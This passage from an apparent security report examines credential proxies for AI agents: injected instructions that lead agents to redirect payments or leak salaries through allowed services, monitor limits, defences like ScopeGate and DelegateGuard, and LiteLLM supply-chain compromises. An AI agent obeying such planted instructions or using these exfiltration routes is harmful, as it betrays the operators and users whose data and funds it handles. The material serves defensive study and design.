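In some configurations, the researchers could also extract the credential itself, for example with a workflow that made n8n transmit it. GitGuardian's report describes another method, which works only on unpatched instances. A flaw in the component that handles Git repositories let people who could edit workflows read files on the server, including the encryption key and the database of encrypted credentials. With both, an attacker could decrypt every stored credential on their own machine. n8n has fixed this flaw, but 58% of the instances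 GitGuardian scanned in March ran a version with at least one known security problem.

A separate credential proxy with origin binding should prevent both kinds of extraction, as long as the attacker stays confined to the tool server. It would not stop an unauthorised workflow from using a key at the service the key is for. Revoking the leaked n8n token would not stop such a workflow either, because, as Smith notes, it doesn't undo earlier changes to workflows. An attacker who had scheduled a workflow to run every night could keep receiving data without holding any token or key.

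### Permitted actions with harmful values

A tool that changes which account receives a shop's payments is useful to both the shop's owner and a thief, and their requests differ only in the account number.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines LangChain, LlamaIndex and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All three let developers limit which tools the model can call, but by default none of them checks whether the values in a particular call are permitted. In a demonstration with a mock shop, LangChain carried out a call that switched the payments to an attacker's account. All three leave this check to developers by design, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim to have found a software flaw.

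Models differ in how often they follow injected instructions. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models with injected instructions that posed as part of the task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in about 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in about 19%. One flagship model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, never attempted it. Using a better model therefore lowers the risk, but an operator who wants to save money on a high-volume agent may choose one of the cheaper models.

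The usual defence is a policy on requests, such as the rules for methods, paths and bodies described earlier. Mellafe Zuvic's version, ScopeGate, also compares values with lists the operator wrote in advance. It refused the change of account because the new number wasn't on the list. It also caps amounts and requires a unique key for each payment, which limits repeated payments.

ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and allowed all ten legitimate calls. It also refused all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal and could try again. An earlier prototype had let one of the prepared attempts through because it accepted "not a number" as an amount, and that value is not greater than any ceiling.

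A list of permitted values works for payout accounts, which rarely change, but less well for refunds, which may go to any customer. A refund below the ceiling to a real customer passes every check even if nobody asked for it. The list must also come from a source that the model can't influence. If an agent can add accounts to it, an attacker can have the agent add theirs and then send the payout there.

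Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate inside the agent's own application, against an attacker who controlled only text. Hostile code in that application could skip ScopeGate's check. If the attacker controls the application's process, the check has to run in a separate one, such as a sidecar or a central gateway.

### Data that leaves through an allowed service

The comment that publishes salaries from `payroll` on a public issue is an example of a general limit on request policies. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proves this limit for any monitor that doesn't look at message content, even one that checks who is asking, for what purpose, with which operation and for which destination. If the monitor permits a harmless message to a destination that outsiders can read, it must also permit a message there that contains a secret, because the two are identical in everything it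 checks.

Checking the body against a schema doesn't get around this limit if the schema allows free text.

The researchers tested their monitor, also called DelegateGuard, on five office tasks with instructions planted in the material the agent read. The monitor reduced the number of attacked runs in which a small, rather old model leaked data from 38 of 45 to nine. All nine were in the code-review task, where the agent had to comment in a public repository. Each task had nine attacked runs, so the monitor prevented every leak in the other four tasks and none in code review.

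In a separate test, they compared several defences against 26 attacks and five legitimate actions:

| Defence | Attacks that leaked data (of 26) | Legitimate actions blocked (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| List of allowed destinations | 3 | 0 |
| Rules for which kinds of data may go where | 3 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |
| Block on any message that contains the secret | 0 | 4 |

A plain list of destinations did as well as DelegateGuard against this kind of leak. DelegateGuard does better at other things, such as refusing actions after the user has cancelled the task. The content block stopped every leak but also most legitimate work, because an assistant that summarises a confidential contract has to send confidential text to its user.

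Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend combining the two, with content checks at destinations that outsiders can read. This would presumably have stopped all the leaks in their test without blocking any legitimate actions, since the four that were blocked all went to the user or to internal records. But their content check searched for a planted marker. Real salaries can be reworded, put in a table or given as a sum, and a filter that matches only the original text will miss them.

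An attacker can also send data to a different account at an allowed service, as in the attack on Claude Cowork, unless the proxy rejects or overwrites keys that the caller adds. Docker's proxy leaves such keys in place in plain HTTP requests, so an operator who relies on it should block plain HTTP to outside services.

Some services accept uploads without a login, or through a link that contains its own permission, so checking keys doesn't stop an attacker from sending data to them. An attacker can also send data out with the developer's own token, because GitHub lets its users comment on most public repositories, including any that belong to the attacker. Only a rule that restricts the request path to the company's own repositories prevents this.

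### Secrets in replies

A service that repeats a request's headers in its reply can give the tool server the real key. BoxLite, a sandbox for agents, suggests that developers verify their setup by calling such a service. A worthless secret is safer for this test, because code in the sandbox can read whatever the proxy doesn't remove from the reply.

Some proxies search replies for the key, but the search catches only part of this. Novita, another sandbox provider, says only that its proxy "attempts" to restore the placeholder in replies that match a stored secret and use a supported format.

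A search for the exact key fails if the service has changed it in any way. Base64, a common way to write data as letters and digits, converts three bytes at a time, so the same key can have three different encodings, depending on where it starts within a three-byte group. A filter that looks for the encoding of the key on its own will usually miss a key in the middle of a longer encoded text.

n8n had an accident of this sort, though in a request token rather than a reply. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65599* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, n8n put a whole Google private key into a token field meant for the key's identifier. The token was Base64-encoded, so anyone who logged or inspected it could recover the key.

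Hiding a secret in one place also doesn't remove other copies. GitLab's *CVE-2026-65589* (2026) describes how n8n masked certain keys on screen but wrote them in plain text to each workflow run's records, where other users could read them.

Avoiding the reflection is safer than cleaning up after it. An operator can bind a key only to services that don't echo requests and block the tool server from using those services' debugging functions. If a tool needs only a few fields of each reply, the proxy can pass on those fields and drop the rest.

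### Operations that issue new credentials

A filter can search only for secrets it has been given, so it misses a new token that a service creates and returns. The attacker can copy that token and use it from anywhere, even though the original key never left the proxy. If the attacker instead registers their own public key, for example as a deploy key, the reply contains no secret to find.

The operator should block operations that issue credentials or give equivalent access, except OAuth logins and refreshes, where the proxy can replace the new tokens with placeholders. An operator will probably think of the operations with "key" or "token" in their names, but others are harder to find. A service may return a temporary download link that works for whoever has it, and an invitation to a project gives another person access under their own login. Permission to change a build script can be as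 valuable as a new key, because the service may run the script with its own secrets. Similarly, creating a workflow in n8n doesn't issue a credential, but it lets the author use credentials already stored there.

### Redirects and changed addresses

If a proxy follows redirects itself and keeps the header, it sends the key to whatever host the redirect names. A proxy can avoid this by passing the redirect back to the tool server. If the tool server follows it, the new request goes through the origin check like any other.

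Passing a redirect back to the tool server can still leak a key sent in the URL, as FRED's is. The service may copy the full URL into the redirect, where the tool server can read the key.

Programs also fail to enforce their own origin rules. n8n lets users restrict a credential to certain domains, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-54304* (2026) describes an n8n component for SecurityScorecard that ignored the restriction. Its report download function accepted an address from the user and sent the SecurityScorecard token with the request, whatever the domain. A platform with hundreds of components can easily have one that skips the check. A proxy avoids this by checking every request at a single point, just before it leaves.

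In DNS rebinding, an attacker changes the address behind an approved name after the proxy has checked it. This seldom yields the key over HTTPS, because the proxy also checks the certificate, and the attacker's machine has no valid one for `api.github.com`. Plain HTTP has no such check. According to its *Secrets* page, the sandbox microsandbox compares each allowed host with both the DNS answers and the TLS identity it observes.

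None of these checks helps if the configured host is hostile, so E2B, which also runs sandboxes for agents, tells its users to choose hosts they trust.

Allowed hosts that get no key are also a risk. Anthropic's deployment guide warns that its sandbox's default proxy reads only the hostname the client supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Code inside the sandbox can therefore sometimes present an allowed name and reach a different host behind the same network provider. The attacker gains no key this way but can send out data.

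### Secrets the proxy doesn't cover

A proxy protects only the keys it was given. A tool server may also have access to the cloud machine's identity, the developer's SSH agent, browser cookies, and keys in old configuration files. Infisical says its Agent Vault "does not sandbox the agent" and recommends a sandbox if the agent should not reach other local resources.

A sandbox that blocks the cloud's metadata service and contains only the project folder removes most of these, but it can't remove secrets from the material the tool server is supposed to fetch. A private repository may contain a database password that someone committed years ago, and an issue may quote a key from a log. The proxy delivers both as ordinary content. GitGuardian found one n8n workflow with an SSH deploy key written directly into it, so encrypting the stored credentials didn't protect the key.

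Operators can search repositories and workflows for such secrets and replace the ones they find. They should start with the repositories the agent can read, since a forgotten key there is as exposed as one in the tool server's environment.

### Does isolation solve prompt injection?

Some companies that sell credential isolation describe it almost as a solution to prompt injection. WorkOS, which sells login services, says its proxy leaves the agent with "nothing worth stealing". It quotes the engineer Christian Posta, who argues that prompt injection, exfiltration and accidental disclosure are different ways for a working credential to leave the agent. Onyx says an agent cannot "leak, log, misuse" credentials it doesn't possess. Deno, which makes a JavaScript runtime, says placeholders block the most common attack path, in which a prompt injection is used to steal a secret.

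Other vendors are more cautious about the same technique. Vercel's *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* says the proxy prevents copying but "doesn't prevent misuse during active runtime". Akeyless' *Prompt Injection Protection for AI Agents* says that removing stored secrets doesn't stop an agent from following bad instructions with valid permissions. DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model* takes a middle position, saying that a proxy turns theft into "at worst, an attempted misuse" that scope and policy can still catch.

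The evidence supports the narrow claim that an agent can't reveal a key it never receives. CapSeal's and Corvic's tests are consistent with that claim, within their limits. The evidence doesn't support Onyx's use of the word "misuse", at least for isolation alone, because GitGuardian's researchers used stored credentials without reading them. Onyx's product also lets a person approve important actions, which does address misuse.

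Posta's description leaves out attacks that never needed the victim's key. In the theft from private GitHub repositories and the attack on Claude Cowork, the attackers wanted data. Deno may be right that stealing keys is the most common aim, but too few incidents have been published to check this by counting real attacks by aim.

DataRobot's position fits the evidence best, but its "at worst" is too optimistic. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a policy that ignores content can't catch a secret in a public comment that it permits, so this kind of misuse succeeds.

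Isolation removes the problem of key theft but leaves the problem of misuse. Misuse was already possible, since someone with a copied key could use it with no proxy in the way, so it is slightly unfair to say that isolation only moves the problem from theft to misuse. Kenney and colleagues, who work for a vendor, call isolation "necessary rather than sufficient".

### Defences against misuse

Misuse is easier to prevent in a component that has more information about the task than the proxy does. The host application has the developer's request, and a gateway may be able to identify the user and tool behind a call. Kenney and colleagues recommend using CaMeL alongside isolation. CaMeL, which CapSeal's speed tests included in simplified form, works out the sequence of actions from the user's request and enforces rules on each tool call, so text that the agent reads later has less influence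 over what it does. This works well for a request such as "summarise issue 42" but poorly for "do what issue 42 asks", because the plan then has to come from the untrusted text.

An operator can also split the work between two agents, each with its own tool server and key, because an agent that reads public issues doesn't need access to `payroll` and one with access to `payroll` doesn't need to post in public. Messages between the agents can still carry hostile instructions or private data, so the split only helps if they exchange little, preferably in a fixed format.

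Human approval is most useful just before an action that the operator can't reverse. In its guidance, OpenAI suggests that companies identify the most consequential thing an agent can complete before another independent decision is needed. If an agent reads customer records and drafts replies, approval can stop a bad message from being sent, but the agent has already read the records and may disclose what it read in some other way.

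Finally, someone has to check for misuse that got through the proxy. The signs at the outside service are new keys, unfamiliar workflows and messages nobody remembers requesting. The proxy's log helps establish when the misuse happened, but each harmful request may look ordinary there. GitGuardian advises n8n operators to also collect logs outside n8n, because an attacker can delete a malicious workflow after it has run.

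## What happens if the proxy itself fails or is compromised?

Credential isolation puts the keys for many tool servers in one proxy process, so an attacker who takes over the proxy can copy them all.

### Twenty servers or one proxy

Suppose a company runs 20 tool servers with one key each, and an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over each server within a year, independently of the others. (The numbers here are invented.) On average, the company loses 20 × 0.05 = 1 key a year. The chance that it loses at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

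If the company moves all 20 keys into a proxy with a 1% chance of compromise, the average loss falls to 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 keys. But the company now has a 1% chance of losing all 20 at once, which was practically impossible before.

| Situation | Average keys copied | At least one | Five or more | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 servers, independent | 1 | 64% | 0.26% | practically 0 |
| 20 servers that always fall together | 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
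| One proxy | 0.2 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If we compare only averages, the number of servers doesn't matter. The proxy is better if its chance of compromise is lower than a single server's, which is 5% here, and worse if it is higher.

Losing 20 keys may be much more than 20 times as bad as losing one, because an attacker can combine them. Someone with the keys to both the source code and the release system can do more harm than two thieves with one key each. Comparing the average number of keys lost leaves this out. If harm grows with the square of the number of keys lost, the average harm is 1.95 for the separate servers (the variance, 0.95, plus the square of the mean, 1) and 0.01 × 20² = 4 for the proxy. The proxy is then the worse choice unless its chance of compromise is below about 0.49%.

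The assumption that the separate servers are compromised independently favors them, because tool servers often share packages, and a poisoned release of one package can reach all 20 on the same day. The table's second row shows the extreme case, where the proxy is better in every column.

The 1% is the hardest number to defend because the proxy's callers are the tool servers, and there is a 64% chance that at least one of them turns hostile during the year. If that gave the attacker even a 1.6% chance of breaking into the proxy, this route alone would account for the whole 1%.

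The table also counts only copied keys, not misuse through a working proxy.

### How attackers reached LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway between a company's applications and language model providers. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, organisations use it to store their keys for every AI provider, control who may use them and track the cost. It therefore acts as a credential proxy for model keys.

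The attack began in a different project, Trivy, a security scanner that many companies run automatically on their software. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, trace Trivy's compromise to an unsafe type of automated job on GitHub. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) describes how a group called TeamPCP then used a Trivy service account to publish a malicious version of the scanner on 19 March.

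LiteLLM's build system downloaded the Trivy scanner without pinning it to an exact version. According to *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's founders (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), all the build steps shared one environment, which held the long-lived credentials for publishing releases in its environment variables. As far as the founders could tell, the compromised scanner read those credentials and the attackers used them to publish their own versions of LiteLLM. The scanner didn't need the publishing credentials, so running it in a separate environment without them would have prevented the theft.

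The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52, according to FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the attack to PyPI.

Accounts differ on how long the packages stayed available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. An NHS Digital alert (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38, three hours after the first upload, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) also gives about three hours. LiteLLM says anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 may be affected, which is the safest period to use.

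The malicious code searched for environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords, and credentials for cloud services and Kubernetes. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. Trend Micro counted more than 50 categories of targeted secrets and found a lasting backdoor and tools for spreading through Kubernetes clusters. Version 1.82.8 included a startup file that ran the code whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

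However, the attack largely missed gateways running from LiteLLM's official Docker image, because that image pins its dependencies. It threatened people who had installed the Python package without pinning its version, sometimes unknowingly, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can depend on it. The attack could have exposed every service key in a credential proxy that installed the package, but none in a tool server that held only placeholders.

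The number of victims is uncertain. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153 GB archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, and that another company, CloudSEK, counted close to 2,500 exposed organisations. These figures don't show how many of those organisations suffered a further break-in. SOCRadar (2026) also mentions about 434,000 files from build systems. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes these as 434,000 "software pipelines", a much larger claim.

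### The second attack, in October

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists signed images, immutable Docker tags, and a publishing account tied to one office laptop. On 21 October, the release pipeline still built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

The attackers got in with a master key, an administrator's password for a whole system. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises LiteLLM's own analysis. On 27 May, someone committed a configuration file containing the master key for LiteLLM's experimental agent platform to a public repository. The team noticed and flagged the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, 136 days later, the attackers used it to enter the platform and extract the GitHub token that the platform's agents used to propose code changes. The token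 belonged to an owner of the whole organisation, and its scope was no narrower than the owner's.

The attacker also used this access to steal two engineers' tokens. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could publish a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the malicious release and another to approve it.

(Early reports, including Help Net Security's, relayed LiteLLM's suspicion that the attacker had found the tokens in logs. LiteLLM later said that some of its early statements were wrong and published the analysis as the definitive account.)

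This attack did reach the gateways. Several Docker tags, including `latest`, pointed to the malicious image for about two and a half hours. According to The Vanguard USA, the security company Wiz found that the malware queried the table where a LiteLLM gateway stores its provider keys. Wiz puts the number of PyPI downloads at about 49,000, though a download doesn't necessarily mean a compromised machine.

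The agent platform's token should have been easy to limit. If the platform had used a GitHub App that could only propose changes to a few repositories, the leaked master key would still have been a serious problem, but it would not have given the attacker control of every repository.

### An earlier case at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed a similar problem on 31 May 2024. It had detected unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for running small applications and storing the secrets they need, and suspected that someone had obtained some of those secrets.

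Hugging Face revoked the affected access tokens that it had issued itself and told their owners. It also moved the secrets to a key management service, which holds encryption keys separately from the data they protect. But the operator of a central store usually can't revoke keys that other companies issued, so Hugging Face could only advise its users to replace those. A vendor that runs a remote credential proxy usually can't revoke them either, so its customers need their own list of the keys they have put there.

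### When checks fail

A proxy "fails open" if it keeps serving requests when a check is broken or can't run. METR's app did this when its login silently switched off. LiteLLM had several flaws with the same effect. According to LiteLLM, a caller could exploit one of them to reach management functions without logging in by manipulating the `Host` header, but only in deployments that met three conditions. Another let attackers bypass the login if the operator had enabled an optional token format. A third was an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks callers' keys.

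A proxy that fails closed refuses requests when something goes wrong. In February 2026, a LiteLLM gateway whose rules allowed all Anthropic models refused a newly added one for about three hours because the gateway had not updated its internal list (LiteLLM). The mistake annoyed users but exposed nothing.

Operators should test whether the proxy fails open, because a proxy in that state looks healthy. They can disconnect the policy service, the user database and anything else the checks depend on, one at a time, and confirm that requests stop.

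### Secrets in the proxy's logs

The LiteLLM gateway lets operators add guardrails, which are custom checks on requests. If a guardrail returned the whole request, the gateway logged it, including the `Authorization` header in plain text. Administrators could read the keys from that header in the spending logs, and anyone with access to the company's monitoring system could read them there. LiteLLM fixed the leak in March 2026 and lists its duration as unknown.

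Masking secrets in logs is a sensible precaution, but it can crash the proxy. In August, LiteLLM began passing its record of failed attempts through a function that masks credentials. The function copied the record with each retry, roughly doubling the record's size each time. When one customer's model provider kept failing and its cache server was unreachable, a single process grew to 61 GB of memory and the gateways crashed repeatedly over three days.

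As with CapSeal's checks, it is safer to attach the real key last, after all logging and guardrails.

### Exposed administration and mixed-up tenants

A proxy's administration interface lets its users add keys and decide where the proxy sends them. ITPro describes two flaws that the security company Check Point found in LiteLLM. One let any user, even one with read-only access, reach administrative functions. The other let any user redirect requests, including the provider's key, to their own server. The second was a failure of origin binding, and using placeholders in tool servers would not have helped.

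LiteLLM could also launch stdio tool servers, so it had the problem OX Security reported with commands in configurations. Before the fix in April, anyone with a valid LiteLLM key could use that function. Afterwards, only administrators could. The remedy for all these flaws is both to patch them and to put administration on a separate address that tool servers can't reach.

If several tenants, such as teams or customers, share a proxy, it also has to keep their data and credentials separate. LiteLLM's release notes list a fix for analytics pages that disclosed one tenant's information to another. A worse mistake for a credential proxy is to cache an access token under the service's name alone. The next tenant to call that service would then use the previous tenant's account, and neither the proxy nor the service would report an error.

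Sometimes the service catches the error when a proxy mixes up keys, though most services have no safeguard that would do this. OpenAI encrypts parts of some replies for the organisation whose key made the request. When LiteLLM spread one conversation over keys from different organisations, OpenAI couldn't decrypt those parts and rejected the follow-up requests.

### Outages

If all 20 tool servers depend on one proxy, they all stop working when it fails. In April 2026, LiteLLM reported that a short database outage could take down its whole gateway. The gateway's attempt to reconnect froze the program for 30 to 120 seconds, so Kubernetes treated it as dead and killed it.

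Running several copies of the proxy helps if they don't all depend on the same database. Caching keys in memory also lets the proxy keep running through a short outage of its store. But a key or permission revoked in the store keeps working until the cached copy expires, so cached copies should last minutes rather than days.

### The first secret

A proxy should encrypt the keys it stores, but then it needs another key to decrypt them. LiteLLM uses a "salt key" for this, or the master key if the operator hasn't set a salt key, according to LiteLLM's *Rotating the Master Key*.

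Encryption protects a stolen copy of the database as long as the thief doesn't also have the decryption key, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the gateway's machine. *Breaking LiteLLM*, which describes how a user with few privileges could take over a gateway, notes that the salt key is on the same host and that some provider keys are in the configuration in plain text.

An administrator could type in the first secret each time the proxy starts, but then the proxy can't restart unattended. A more practical option is a key management service that decrypts data for the proxy without revealing its own key. The proxy can authenticate with a workload identity, so no password has to be stored on disk. An attacker inside the proxy can still ask the service to decrypt everything, but those requests leave a record outside the proxy, and the operator can cut off its access. The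 service isolates its key from the proxy much as the proxy isolates credentials from processes that agents can influence, but the operator must still trust whoever administers the service.

### Smaller and separate proxies

Many of LiteLLM's flaws were in features that a credential proxy doesn't need, such as spending reports, custom guardrails and the launching of tool servers. A program that only identifies callers, checks requests and attaches keys has less code for attackers to exploit. But it can't be tiny, because it needs code to sign AWS requests, parse GraphQL and replace OAuth tokens. It also relies on a TLS library and an operating system that its developers didn't write.

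Operators can also run one proxy per service or tenant. If the company in the example splits its 20 keys among four independent proxies, each with a 1% chance of compromise, the average loss stays at 0.2 keys. The chance of losing at least five rises to 3.9%, but the chance of losing all 20 becomes negligible. If harm grows with the square of the number of keys, the average harm falls from 4 to about 1, lower than for the separate servers.

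The calculation again depends on the proxies failing independently. Four copies of the same program share its flaws and would install the same poisoned update, though updating them on different days helps with the poisoned update. Each proxy also needs its own first secret, because an attacker in one proxy could use a shared secret to unlock the others' stores.

A proxy can fetch each key from a vault when a request needs it and discard it soon after, instead of loading every key at startup. An attacker who copies the proxy's memory once then gets only the recently used keys. An attacker who keeps control of the proxy can still request the rest, so the vault should limit how many keys the proxy can fetch and raise an alarm if it suddenly requests all of them.

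### Pinned dependencies

Pinning protected LiteLLM's Docker image in March, but pinning to a version name is not always reliable. Boost Security found that attackers had redirected 75 of the 76 version tags of Trivy's GitHub component to malicious code. Pinning to a cryptographic hash of the file is safer because changed code has a different hash.

A signature shows which pipeline produced a file. Signatures would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker controlled LiteLLM's pipeline and used it to sign the malicious release. Waiting a few days before installing an ordinary update would have helped, since LiteLLM withdrew the release within hours.

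Delaying an update is risky when it fixes a security flaw. In March, LiteLLM advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a newer one. The SQL injection flaw it later disclosed affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so someone who followed the advice and then forgot to upgrade could have stayed exposed. A team that pins versions also needs someone to read security notices and decide which updates to install right away.

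LiteLLM has announced that it will release fixes for its most severe flaws to organisations through a private registry before publishing them, because AI agents can quickly turn a public patch into an attack. This gives organisations with access to the registry time to patch before the fix is public, but users of the public version have to wait longer for it.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in memory that even the machine's administrator can't read. Combined with remote attestation, a way to prove to another machine which program is running, this can protect a proxy on a computer that its operator doesn't fully trust:

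1. The operator calculates a hash of the approved proxy software and gives it to the key store.
2. The processor loads the proxy into protected memory and calculates the hash of what it loaded.
3. The processor signs a statement containing this hash and a public key that the proxy has just created.
4. The key store checks the signature and the hash, then sends the secrets encrypted so that only this proxy can read them.

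This also solves most of the first-secret problem, because the machine's disk doesn't need to contain anything that unlocks the store.

But attestation proves only which software started. An attacker who exploits a flaw in an approved proxy still gets inside the protected memory. If an operator automatically approved the hash of every official release, the October malware would have passed attestation. Researchers have also broken several of these processor designs, some by tampering with the hardware, so this protection is weaker against someone with physical access to the machine.

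Trusted hardware is therefore worth using mainly when the threat is the machine's owner or administrator, for example when a company runs its proxy in somebody else's data centre. It would not have prevented most of the failures at LiteLLM.

### Rehearsed rotation

Rotating a key, which means replacing it with a new one, achieves little if the old key still works. This problem contributed to both LiteLLM attacks. SOCRadar traces the March chain back to a credential that its owner had rotated but not fully revoked. 24 Канал's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the researcher Kevin Beaumont as saying that some of the keys stolen in March still worked almost five months later, although the affected organisations said they had replaced them.

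In a routine rotation, the operator creates the new key, loads it into the proxy, checks that the tools work, and then revokes the old key. Finally, the operator should try the old key to confirm that it fails. After a theft, the operator should revoke the old key first, even though some tools will stop working.

If the proxy is compromised, the operator needs to replace its keys quickly. At 15 minutes per key, one person needs five hours to replace 20 keys. The Vanguard USA reports that the October attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials within about four and a half hours. A rehearsal shows which keys take longest to replace and which have no known owner, and the operator can script the other replacements.

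Rotation of the proxy's own secrets also needs to be rehearsed, preferably on a copy of the database. LiteLLM warns that rotating the master key incorrectly can leave the stored credentials unreadable, which would cause an outage.

Rotation also has to happen in the right order, because an attacker who is still in the proxy can copy each new key as it arrives. The operator should revoke the old keys, build a clean proxy from versions known to be safe, give it a new first secret, and only then load the new keys.
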